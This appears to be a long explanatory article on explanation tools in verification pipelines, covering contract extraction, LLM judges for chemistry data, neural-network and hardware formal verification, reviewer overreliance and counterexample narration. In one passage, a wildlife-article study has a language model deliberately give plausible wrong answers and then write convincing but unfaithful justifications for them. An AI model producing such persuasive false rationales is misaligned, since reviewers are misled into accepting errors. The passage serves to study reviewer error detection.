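# Building and testing explanation tools for verification pipelines

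## What a verification pipeline is and what explanations add to it

A verification pipeline is a sequence of automated and human checks that an output must pass before anyone acts on it. The output can be a chip design, a program, a neural network's classification or a language model's answer. The verifier is the automated part of the pipeline, a solver, test suite or fact-checking model that returns a verdict. The reviewer is the person who accepts or rejects the output. Some pipelines also contain an explainer, which produces explanations for the reviewer and may be an algorithm, a solver or a language model. An explanation is anything that shows the reviewer why a check failed, why a model made its decision, or what supports an answer. The target model is the model whose decision or answer the explainer must explain.

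Legal review before a merger is a simple example. The buyer's lawyers receive a "data room" of shareholder agreements, employment contracts and regulatory filings, and have to find facts in it, such as which country's law governs a contract. In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe LEXI, an unfinished system they developed for this work with a corporate law firm. For each document and question, a language model gives an answer, a note on how it reached that answer, and one or more verbatim passages with page numbers. It also labels the answer as exact (copied from the document), inferred (deduced or reformatted) or not found. Software then searches the document for each quoted passage and highlights the ones it finds on the source page, so the lawyer can tell from a missing highlight that a citation wasn't traced. The lawyer confirms, edits or rejects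 each answer, and only reviewed answers go into the client's report.

The automated check confirms that the quoted words exist in the contract, but not that they support the answer, which is what needs checking when the answer is inferred. For example, a governing-law clause that a later amendment replaced would pass because it is still in the old contract. The evidence on LEXI's extraction is also limited. An expert compared 41 answers with reference annotations and found that all 41 matched, but did not compare the quoted passages, so nobody yet knows how often the lawyer is looking at the right evidence.

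*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, illustrates how hard it is for software to check more than the presence of a string. A program can search the judgment for a legal citation, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. Checking a free-text field would require a second language model, which may also hallucinate.

bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, took the second-model route. One model extracted records of experiments on the chemical recycling of PET plastic from 561 papers. Another model, the judge, read each paper alongside each record, and gave a verdict with written reasons, citations and a proposed correction where it saw a fault. It accepted 67.5% of the 3,942 records as written. To see how far anyone should trust such verdicts, the researchers checked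 112 records by hand and agreed with the judge on 96 of them, or 85.7%. They had deliberately picked a hard sample, which included every benchmark record on which the judge and a simpler string-matching grader disagreed.

The human check agreed with the judge on 43 of the 51 disputed records and on all 49 sampled records that both graders had accepted. The reported counts imply that it agreed on only 4 of the 12 records that both graders had flagged, so in this small sample most records flagged by both were false alarms. The judge also assesses only the records that the extractor wrote, so it gives no verdict on experiments that the extractor skipped, even though it has the whole paper.

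### Three settings

The oldest of the three settings is formal verification of hardware and software. An engineer writes a property, for instance that a circuit must acknowledge every request within three clock cycles. A model checker, a program that mathematically analyses every behaviour the design allows, then tries to prove the property. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a concrete input or execution trace that violates it. For a circuit, the counterexample lists the signal values in each cycle.

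That is much more than a bare "fail", but most of the work remains. *Why does it fail?* (2026) points out that formal verification has no test cases as such. The situation in which the error occurs is implicit in the counterexample, and someone has to reconstruct it to understand the failure. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, estimates that this takes hours or days per bug, because the engineer must follow signals backward through the trace while comparing them with the code and the specification. Software traces are just as hard to work with. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the software checker of that name by members of its development team, describes traces of hundreds of steps, cluttered with variables that the solver introduced. An expert in formal methods can use such a trace, but an ordinary software engineer can barely read it.

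A passing result also needs interpretation. When ESBMC finds no violation, its guarantee is bounded, meaning that it covers executions only up to a certain depth. A program can also pass while violating a requirement that the engineer forgot to write down.

Formal verification of neural networks addresses a similar question about a learned function. Given a network f, an input x, a set Ω(x) of permitted variations on x, and a property P, the verifier must determine whether f(x′) satisfies P for every x′ in Ω(x). *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) gives the example of an image of a handwritten 7. Ω(x) contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and P holds if the network scores "7" higher than every other digit.

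The verifier searches for a violation, so SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that practical verifiers are incomplete and may fail to decide a query. In the results tables of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), many rows give only an instance number, the word UNSAT and the tools' running times. That is enough to rank solvers, but a reviewer who has to approve the network learns from UNSAT only that the decision holds throughout Ω(x), not which parts of the image it depends on. SAT gives the reviewer an altered image, which may look just like the original when ε is small.

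The lawyers and the chemists belong to the remaining setting, in which people check AI answers and reasoning. The verifier returns a matched passage, a score or an accept-or-reject label, and it is far less reliable than a solver. A reviewer who sees only "reject" on a chemistry record with a dozen fields cannot tell which field is wrong. The judge most often corrected the mass of the catalyst. Bin Javaid and colleagues suggest this is because papers tend to state absolute masses once, in the methods section, and then report variations as ratios in a results table. Without a pointer to both places, the reviewer has to reread the paper. When the output is a line of reasoning rather than an extracted fact, there may be no passage to point to, and someone has to follow the steps.

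### The load on reviewers

All three settings end with a person, and there is now good data from one company on how that person is affected when AI raises the volume of work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that reviewers normally approve before they enter the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main estimates are based on the 564 developers with at least three active months.

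The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around half.

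Neither reversals of merged changes nor follow-up fixes showed a decline in quality, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop. They also warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The study covers a single firm that is unusually keen on AI and has no cap on tool spending, so its numbers will not apply directly elsewhere. But a reviewer with twice the load has less time for each counterexample or citation and will rely more on whatever summary comes with it, so the summary's accuracy matters a great deal.

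### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. An explanation can easily have one without the other, and most of the problems with explanation tools start with this mismatch.

A user study by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gives an unusually clear example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The study tested how well people catch errors in facts that an AI system extracts from articles. The language model had made no errors on the three wildlife articles, so the researchers changed the prompt to ask for plausible but incorrect answers. For a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct answer about technology was motion-activated cameras, and the model's false answer was drones with thermal cameras. The researchers then gave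 the model the article and the false answer and asked it to justify the answer. In some cases it instead explained why the answer was wrong. When it did justify the answer, the justification was unfaithful, however plausible it sounded, because the real reason for the answer was the instruction to give an incorrect one.

The opposite failure is a provably correct explanation from which the reviewer learns nothing. It is easiest to see with an abductive explanation, which is a set of input features that, held fixed, guarantees the model's decision while the others vary within a stated range. In the notation above, a set of features X qualifies if f(x′) satisfies P for every x′ in Ω(x) that agrees with x on all of X. If X is every pixel in the image, the only image left is the original, so the decision cannot change and the guarantee holds. Boumazouza and colleagues call this the trivial explanation.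 To avoid it, researchers look for minimal sets, where freeing any single feature breaks the guarantee. Feature attribution, a more common kind of explanation, scores each part of the input for its influence on the output and normally carries no such guarantee.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction. They note that methods which analyse an opaque model after the fact can only approximate that reasoning. They also doubt that decision makers need faithfulness, because they think an explanation helps only as far as it lets someone verify the answer.

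Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a tiny change to the input or a rerun. Language models are weak on stability. *ESBMC* lists three sources of variation in their output: repeated runs of the same prompt, model updates, and rewordings that keep the meaning. Two engineers who ask about the same failed check may therefore get different causes. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, since an explainer can repeat the same false account every time.

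### Why explanations are hard to evaluate

A failed formal check at least leaves a record to compare an explanation with. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) uses a language model to narrate hardware counterexamples. Each narrative can be compared with the trace to check whether it names the right clock cycle, signals and failure mechanism, and whether it adds anything the trace does not support.

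A neural network's decision or a language model's answer usually comes with nothing comparable. Every weight and intermediate number is available, but nobody can read a recognisable reason from them. Irons and colleagues knew why their wrong answers were wrong only because they had asked for wrong answers.

So researchers fall back on proxies. One is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs. Another is how useful people say they found the explanation. It is cheaper to get these ratings from a model rater, a language model that judges outputs or explanations in place of a human. Experimenters can also deliberately place errors in the material, called seeded errors, so they know what the reviewer should catch. They can then measure the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers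 reject. This differs from the acceptance rate, which is the share of all outputs that reviewers accept, right or wrong. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

The proxies can disagree badly. In the wildlife study, 162 people judged answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, one had three retrieved paragraphs, and one had the language model's explanation. The explanation did best by several measures. People who had it took 25.4 seconds on the judgments they got right, against 45.8 with the article, and rated their support as more useful (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5). But they also accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct, and they were the worst of the three groups at spotting the wrong ones. Judging from the averages, they caught roughly 40% of the errors, while readers of the article caught somewhat over 70%. Most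 of this gap was not visible in overall accuracy, which was 80.8% with the explanation and 85.7% with the article, with no statistically significant difference across the three groups.

Hardware debugging provides a milder case. Bai and colleagues tried two simple baselines on 38 real failures. One gave a language model the raw trace and asked for the cause; the other first sorted the trace into chronological order. Automated raters compared the stated causes with the known ones and scored the raw-trace version at 0.783 and the sorted version at 0.474. But when the model checker was rerun on the proposed repairs, the sorted version did better. With five attempts allowed, it fixed 31 of the 38 failures, while the raw-trace version fixed 25. With one attempt, the gap shrinks to a single failure. A patch can pass even when the stated cause is wrong, so which version is the better explainer depends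 on whether the pipeline needs an engineer who understands the fault or a patch that passes.

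## Choosing what to explain and where in the pipeline

A team building an explainer must first decide what to explain. It can explain the target model's decision process, which helps a reviewer who asks what the model relied on. It can explain the evidence for the answer, which helps a reviewer who asks whether the answer is right. It can also explain the verifier's verdict, so that the reviewer can see what problem the check found and whether the problem is real. Suppose a model reads a contract and reports that Delaware law governs it. An explanation of the decision process would score the words that pushed the model towards "Delaware". The evidence would be the governing-law clause. An explanation of the verdict might be that the software searched the contract for the quoted clause and could not find it.

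A language model's fluent prose can be mistaken for any of these. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the explanations these models give by default usually present evidence for the answer and do not necessarily reflect how the model reached it. A reviewer who treats such an explanation as a record of the model's reasoning will draw conclusions about the model that the text cannot support.

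Explaining the verdict matters most when the verifier can make mistakes. The judge model in the chemistry study raised false alarms, and a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm much faster if it comes with a reason and a citation. The explainer can also describe how sure the verifier is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares these two kinds of explanation in fact-checking. Each participant saw an explanation of the AI system's verdict on a claim, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither, and then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

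The team also has to decide which outputs to explain. Explaining only the outputs that the verifier rejects saves reviewing time, but it doesn't help reviewers catch wrong outputs that pass, such as an answer based on a governing-law clause that a later amendment replaced.

### Whether the explanation settles the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets someone verify the answer. By "help" they mean complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their view is a reason to focus explanations on evidence, at least where a person decides case by case.

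In Fok and Weld's clearest example, an AI claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person can trust the AI blindly, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its route, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast.

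Explanations that make an AI's answers easy to check help even when the AI is usually wrong. Suppose an AI classifies 10% of images correctly, a person working alone classifies 80% correctly, and the explanations always let the person tell whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the rest alone, so the team gets 82% of the images right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82).

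If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can verify the answer from the quoted passage alone. Highlights don't allow this in a sentiment task. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI rates a film review as positive because of its words of praise, but the critic praised only the special effects and called the film terrible. The highlights show which words influenced the rating, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check whether it is right. Highlights that look odd may lead the reader to reject a correct answer, and even a reader who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

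Fok and Weld support this theory with a table of 29 results from published studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain. The remaining three are unclear, because a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation also produced a gain. The table organises the findings well, but it is not an independent test of the theory, because Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves to results that were already public, and the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable is blurry. For example, a written rationale for a question about a long document counts as unverifiable in one study and as verifiable in another where people could interact with the AI.

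Verification can also be partial. A drawn route that crosses a wall shows that this route is bad, but not that the maze has no route. Similarly, in document extraction, a passage can confirm that a contract names Delaware, but there is no passage to show when the answer is "not found". Fok and Weld expect partial help to be enough in some cases, such as a drawing that covers 90% of the route, but to fail when the question is comparative. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, the shortest path to that exit helps the person little, whereas the shortest paths to all three would settle the question. These are conjectures, but the replaced contract clause is consistent with them, because the old clause looks fine until the reviewer sees the amendment next to it.

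Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, deny that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. They start from an ideal decision maker who uses all the available information perfectly. Let R be the best expected score this decision maker can reach, X the input, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. The explainer computes Z from X and Ŷ, so Z adds nothing new:

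R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

People benefit from an explanation only because they don't use all the information available to them. An explanation can point out something they missed without proving the answer correct.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, in which highlighted words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Randomly placed highlights raised it by 7 points, and the confidence intervals overlap, so much of the gain may have had little to do with which words were highlighted. Fok and Weld's table counts the same experiment as a failure because people working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone. The two papers disagree partly because Guo and colleagues count any improvement in the decision, while Fok and Weld ask whether the person adds anything to the AI.

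Fok and Weld exempt debugging and auditing from their argument, since an account of the decision process may be what those tasks need. If a lung-cancer classifier highlights an artifact outside the lung, an engineer learns something that matters for every future scan. In an auditing example, Guo and colleagues trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge then had to tell whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. This decision concerned the model as a whole, so evidence for any single answer would have been irrelevant. Instead, the judge was given features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more readable parts. Showing the five most important features raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while showing only one made no difference. The judge was a language model standing in for people,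 so this is weak evidence about human auditors.

A reviewer who accepts or rejects individual outputs should normally get evidence, and process explanations should go to the engineers who maintain the target model.

### How and when the reviewer sees it

Showing the explanation before the reviewer has formed a judgment is quicker than holding it back. The case for holding it back comes from work on cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) defines these as interventions at the moment of decision that disrupt quick, habitual reasoning and make the person think analytically. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves pause before settling on the obvious diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely weigh each AI explanation on its merits and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI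 is.

One study tested three forcing designs on a task in which people looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In the first design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In the second, they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, supposedly while the AI processed the image. Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI but didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

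People who make a judgment before seeing the AI's can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate on their own and another with AI advice. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway towards a good adviser's estimate can be sensible, so the average alone does not show that the experts erred.

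In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) remove the AI's influence on human judgment by having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, and the method was better at confirming right AI answers than at stopping wrong ones. In contract review, a lawyer would have to extract every answer by hand, which is the work the pipeline is supposed to save.

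Showing explanations only on request saves reviewers some time. *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, found that explanations slowed people down, though structured ones did so less. Buçinca and colleagues also expected people to engage more with advice they had asked for. But a reviewer who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. A reasonable compromise is to always show the key passage and let reviewers click to see the surrounding detail.

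The display can also leave out the AI's recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person picks a hypothesis to examine and the system supplies evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. This has the advantage of making the person weigh the evidence, but they may ignore good advice along with bad. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested such a system and found that decisions improved but under-reliance rose slightly. A verification pipeline already has an answer to check, so the nearest equivalent is to hide that answer until the reviewer has seen the evidence.

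A language model can also argue both for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, designed this kind of explanation for people who cannot check the answer themselves, since a one-sided case may persuade them whether or not the answer is right. Participants who saw both arguments accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the answer, but each group had only 25 people. When the reviewer can check a source, a conflicting passage is better than a generated objection, because the objection is one more claim to verify.

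An explanation's format can affect how often people accept an AI's suggestion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who disagreed with the AI were 4.9 times as likely to switch to its suggestion when they saw a bar chart as when they saw no explanation, and 6.5 times as likely when they saw the same content as text. Switching is an improvement only when the AI is right, so a team should not choose a format because it persuades people.

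Interactive displays let people investigate a doubt, but Fok and Weld warn that they take more time and effort and can reinforce biases. The placement of an explanation also matters. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed people's attention moving from the shift plan they were supposed to judge to the explanation. LEXI highlights the passage on the contract page itself, which at least keeps the lawyer looking at the contract.

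### VArify, a working prototype

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) faced most of these choices when they built a tool for food scientists who ask a language model research questions. The model draws on FoodAtlas, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between things, such as "oat bran contains linoleic acid". The graph was mined from more than 155,000 scientific papers and covers about 10,000 foods, 194,000 chemicals and 3,000 diseases.

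Each question goes through four stages. A language model first rewrites the question to suit the FoodAtlas graph, so that "Is there evidence that honey helps with cough?" becomes a question about which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough. It then generates four to six subquestions and routes each one to the graph or to a language model that answers from memory. For the graph questions, the software matches every food, chemical and disease to the most similar name in FoodAtlas, however poor the match, and runs a query. A language model then writes an answer from the results. The answer can misstate the retrieved facts, the software can retrieve the wrong facts, or FoodAtlas can contain a fact that its source does not support.

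Lee and colleagues first watched five graduate students use a plain chat window with tables of retrieved facts. The researchers had planted errors in the system, for instance by swapping positive and negative correlations. The students often read the answer, then searched the tables for something that matched it. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

VArify therefore withholds the answer until the scientist ticks a box certifying that they have reviewed a short summary of the retrieved facts and checked the graph for errors. The summary appears beside a diagram of the graph, which has columns for diseases, chemicals and foods, so a claim that a food affects a disease appears as a path through a chemical. The scientist can open the source sentence for facts taken from papers. They can also replace a badly matched name, delete a subquestion or remove a food,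 then rerun the request.

In the evaluation, six food scientists each worked through three quiz questions in sessions of about an hour. One doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that researchers had injected it as an experimental treatment. The same participant got few results on heart disease, traced this to a bad match with "pulmonary heart disease", corrected the match and got more. Both catches depended on the participant already knowing enough to be suspicious. If the software fails to retrieve a relevant fact that the scientist does not know either, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

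The holding-back step had mixed results. One participant looked for answers in the graph before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. Lee and colleagues did not use a comparison interface, plant errors this time, or measure how long participants took. They do not claim that VArify improves verification or reduces overreliance.

The tick box looks like the weakest part of the design, because a scientist can tick it without doing the check. Scientists also don't have to give their own answer first, as participants did in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs. The summary is another risk, because the language model that writes it may omit or distort what the software retrieved. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that scientists could also anchor on the summary. *First Impressions* (2026) gives that anchoring worry some support, since it found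 that AI summaries of user reviews affected people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after them. Showing the source sentences first would probably be safer.

### A specification for document extraction

A team can settle most of this on one page before it writes any code. The example below is for a law firm that uses a tool like LEXI to review contracts before a merger. It covers only single facts, because Irons and colleagues found that for lists and summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with retrieved passages or a model's explanation than with the full document.

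| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| User | A lawyer who knows contract law but has not read every document in the data room. |
| Decision | Accept, correct or reject one extracted fact, such as a contract's governing law, before it goes into the client's report. |
| Error to be caught | The answer rests on a genuine clause that a later amendment has replaced. |
| Explanation shown | The clause, highlighted on its page, beside any passage on the same subject in later documents between the same parties. The extracted answer appears after the lawyer has opened these. The language model adds no argument of its own. For "not found", the lawyer sees which documents the software searched and the closest passages. |
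| Data logged | The answer and passages shown, the pages opened, the time taken, the lawyer's decision and any correction, and what the lawyer based the decision on. |
| Result that ends the project | In a trial with seeded errors, lawyers with the tool reject a smaller share of the outdated answers than lawyers with only the documents and a search box. The project also ends if they reject the same share and save no time. |

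The last row ranks error detection above speed because people in the wildlife study worked faster with the model's explanation but missed more errors. The team should decide before the trial how large a difference would count as meaningful.

The team can also run a cheaper test first, without lawyers. It collects contracts with known amendments and counts how often the software retrieves the amendment along with the original clause. If the software often misses the amendment, the lawyer will see a highlighted clause and no sign of a conflict, so the team should fix the retrieval or drop the tool before recruiting anyone for a trial.

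## Explaining why a formal check failed

When a formal check fails, the explainer has to show where the counterexample trace violates the property and what in the design led to the violation. The counterexample already settles whether the property holds, whereas in contract review the hard part is finding the passage that settles the answer.

### From a trace to a sentence

Consider an arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared resource. When another component raises the signal `req`, the arbiter must raise `grant` in one of the next three cycles. In temporal logic, the notation engineers use for such properties, this is

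G(req → (X grant ∨ XX grant ∨ XXX grant))

where G means "in every cycle" and X means "in the next cycle". The arbiter also has a signal `busy`, which goes high with a grant and should drop in the cycle after `done` goes high. Suppose a bug keeps it high. The model checker might return this trace:

| Signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 ● | 0 | 0 | 0 |
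| `grant` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ● | 0 ● | 0 ● |
| `busy` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `done` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The request in cycle 0 gets its grant in cycle 1, and the transaction ends in cycle 2. In cycle 3, `busy` should be 0 but is still 1. This does not violate the property, which does not refer to `busy`. A new request arrives in cycle 4, but the arbiter withholds the grant because `busy` is still 1. The property fails in cycle 7, the last cycle allowed for the grant. The first incorrect value appears four cycles before the failure.

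To explain this, a tool first drops everything in the trace after cycle 7 and every signal that cannot affect `grant`, because a real trace has many more signals and may continue past the failure. It then looks for the values responsible, starting with `req` and `grant` and following `grant` backward through the code to `busy`. Finally, it states the cause in words: "The request in cycle 4 had no grant by cycle 7, because `busy` stayed high after the previous transaction ended in cycle 2."

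All of this assumes a readable trace, but *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case without one. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translated a short program for finding the largest number in an array into a 7,083-line query. The solver returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. The researchers manually recovered an array of 1,681 elements from the log, but most of the elements had no definite value. Verus's developers have stopped supporting counterexamples because the values were misleading.

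EXVERUS has a language model write a much smaller query about the program's own variables. In this case, the query gives an array of two elements, both −1. The language model can get the query wrong, so for errors in loop invariants (conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop), EXVERUS puts the values into the loop and reruns Verus to confirm that they trigger the error.

These counterexamples go to a language model that repairs the proof, so they are no evidence about human readers. Concrete values seem to help language models. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model answered 65 questions about the actions a machine must take in a given state, and a solver rejected the wrong answers. Feedback that included a counterexample outperformed a list of the violated requirements alone by 18.5 percentage points.

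### Marking the responsible values

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality*, automated matching the property to the trace. Their method puts a red dot on each value that caused the failure, and IBM built it into its commercial model checker, RuleBase. It is intended for a verification engineer who wrote the property but not the circuit. Before she sends the designer a bug report, she needs to know in which cycle the property failed and which of its conditions failed.

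The simplest test for a cause is to flip one value and check whether the trace still violates the property. In the arbiter trace, a grant in cycle 5, 6 or 7 would have answered the request in cycle 4, and without that request no grant would have been required. The table marks these four values with dots (●).

This test does not work when several values are wrong at once. Suppose `a`, `b` and `c` must all be high in every cycle, and all three are low in cycle 0. Raising any one of them leaves the property violated, so by this test nothing caused the failure. Beer and colleagues therefore use a definition of causality by Halpern and Pearl, which lets the tester change other values first. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives a version in which the failure must remain whether the tester makes all of those changes or only some. A value is a cause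 if flipping it after those changes removes the failure. Once `b` and `c` are high, the failure depends on `a` alone, so `a` gets a dot. `b` and `c` get dots for the same reason.

The method explains only the first failure in the trace. If `p` must always be high but is low in cycles 2 and 3, only cycle 2 gets a dot. Beer and colleagues argue that users are usually most interested in the first failure, and that fewer dots are easier to understand.

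Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, and the engineer is waiting for the result, so RuleBase uses an approximation whose running time grows linearly with the trace and the formula. The algorithm goes through the formula part by part, follows only the parts that are false at that point in the trace, and marks the signals that made them false. It sometimes marks a value that the definition of a cause rules out, as in the paper's example of a property with two nested "until" conditions. Chockler, who helped develop the method, writes that the approximate and exact sets agree on all but contrived examples.

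In the arbiter trace, `busy` gets no dot because the property does not mention it. The method never looks at the circuit's code, which makes it fast and lets it work with any model checker. But the dots show only where the property failed, so the engineer still has to find out why. In this trace, the dots all lie in cycles 4 to 7, while the bug first shows in cycle 3. Beer and colleagues report that the dots substantially speed up understanding, but they support this with examples and their experience at IBM, not with timings.

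Some violations only show up when an engineer compares two executions. Horak, Coenen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*, use the example of an arbiter that should treat two processes alike. If swapping the processes' requests does not swap their grants, one process has an unfair advantage. Even for this small circuit, the model checker's output runs to 140 lines. Their tool, HyperVis, finds the values that contributed to the violation and highlights them in the formula, the state diagram and the traces, next to a written description. Six people tried it and gave positive feedback, but the researchers did not measure whether these six understood the failure better or faster with it.

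### Stating the cause in words

A written explanation can connect the missing grant in cycle 7 with the flag that stuck in cycle 3. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis tested this step, which they call causal narrative synthesis, in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*. Their software extracts the failed property, a short slice of the trace and the most relevant signal changes. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to explain briefly what triggered the failure and which expectation the circuit violated.

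The researchers scored each account on four yes-or-no criteria and called it faithful only if it met all four. They used eight counterexamples from four circuit designs. For each one they wrote down the failing cycle, the key signals and the failure mechanism before running the model, then checked these answers in a second, blind pass. The table gives their results, along with the answers that would be correct for the arbiter trace.

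| Criterion | Answer for the arbiter trace | Original prompt | Improved prompt | Improved prompt, with hints for two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cycle | Cycle 7 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right signal | `busy`, which holds back `grant` | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right mechanism | A flag that never clears | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| No unsupported claim | No signal that is absent from the trace | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
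| Faithful (all four) | | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

With the original prompt, the model always picked the right signals and never invented one. But in longer traces, it sometimes named the cycle where signals began to diverge instead of the cycle where the assertion failed. It also used broad labels for the mechanism, such as "timing error", when the trace supported something more specific.

The equivalent mistake for the arbiter would be to answer "cycle 3". That is wrong by the first criterion, but an engineer looking for the bug might find it more useful than "cycle 7". A good explanation gives both cycles and labels each one.

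The improved prompt described each class of failure more clearly and told the language model the cycle in which the assertion failed. With this prompt, the "right cycle" criterion mostly tests whether the model repeats a number it was given. Including the cycle is sensible when building the tool, since the model checker already identifies it and there is no reason to make the language model infer it. But part of the improvement came from making the question easier.

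The jump from 3 of 8 to 6 of 6 also overstates the gain, because the six cases leave out the two hardest. Those two got hints written specifically for them, which an engineer with a new failure would not have. Krishnamurthy and colleagues claim more cautiously that the shared prompt produces faithful accounts in at least 75% of cases, or 6 of 8. Even that figure comes from the same small set of counterexamples that exposed the original prompt's weaknesses, so the rate on new failures could be lower.

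The fourth criterion is narrower than its name suggests. It counts only unsupported claims about signals, so it can miss an account that names real signals but gives a false reason why one affected another. The mechanism criterion should catch some of these errors, but it checks only whether the account names the right class of failure.

### Why a pass also needs an explanation

A property can pass for reasons unrelated to the design's correctness. Suppose an assumption in the engineer's setup accidentally holds `req` at 0. The arbiter then satisfies "every request gets a grant within three cycles" even with the `busy` bug, because there are no requests. Engineers call this a vacuous pass.

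Vacuous passes are common. Chockler cites IBM's experience that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Each such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the assumptions about the circuit's inputs). These figures come from one company and are more than two decades old, but the mistake is just as easy to make today.

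A vacuity check replaces part of the property with the value that makes the property hardest to satisfy, then reruns the proof. For the arbiter, the tool replaces `grant` with "false", which turns the property into "there is never a request". If that still passes, the original result did not depend on grants, and the tool can report this to the engineer. For a property that passes, RuleBase also offers a witness trace, which is an example execution with its own red dots.

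Some properties pass this check but are still too weak. The rule "the arbiter never gives a grant without a request" is sensible, and its proof can involve many real requests and grants, but the rule would not catch the `busy` bug. Weak properties are a bigger problem when a language model writes the assertions, because it can quickly produce many that look reasonable and pass. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' framework, GPT 5.4 writes the first set of assertions, and mutation testing then checks whether they can detect faults.

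The software puts a small fault into the design, which creates a "mutant", and reruns the proof. If an assertion fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If everything passes, the mutant has survived, and the software sends it back to the language model as a reason to strengthen the assertions. Some mutants are invalid because the edit no longer gives a meaningful circuit, so the score leaves them out:

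effective kill rate = killed / (total − invalid)

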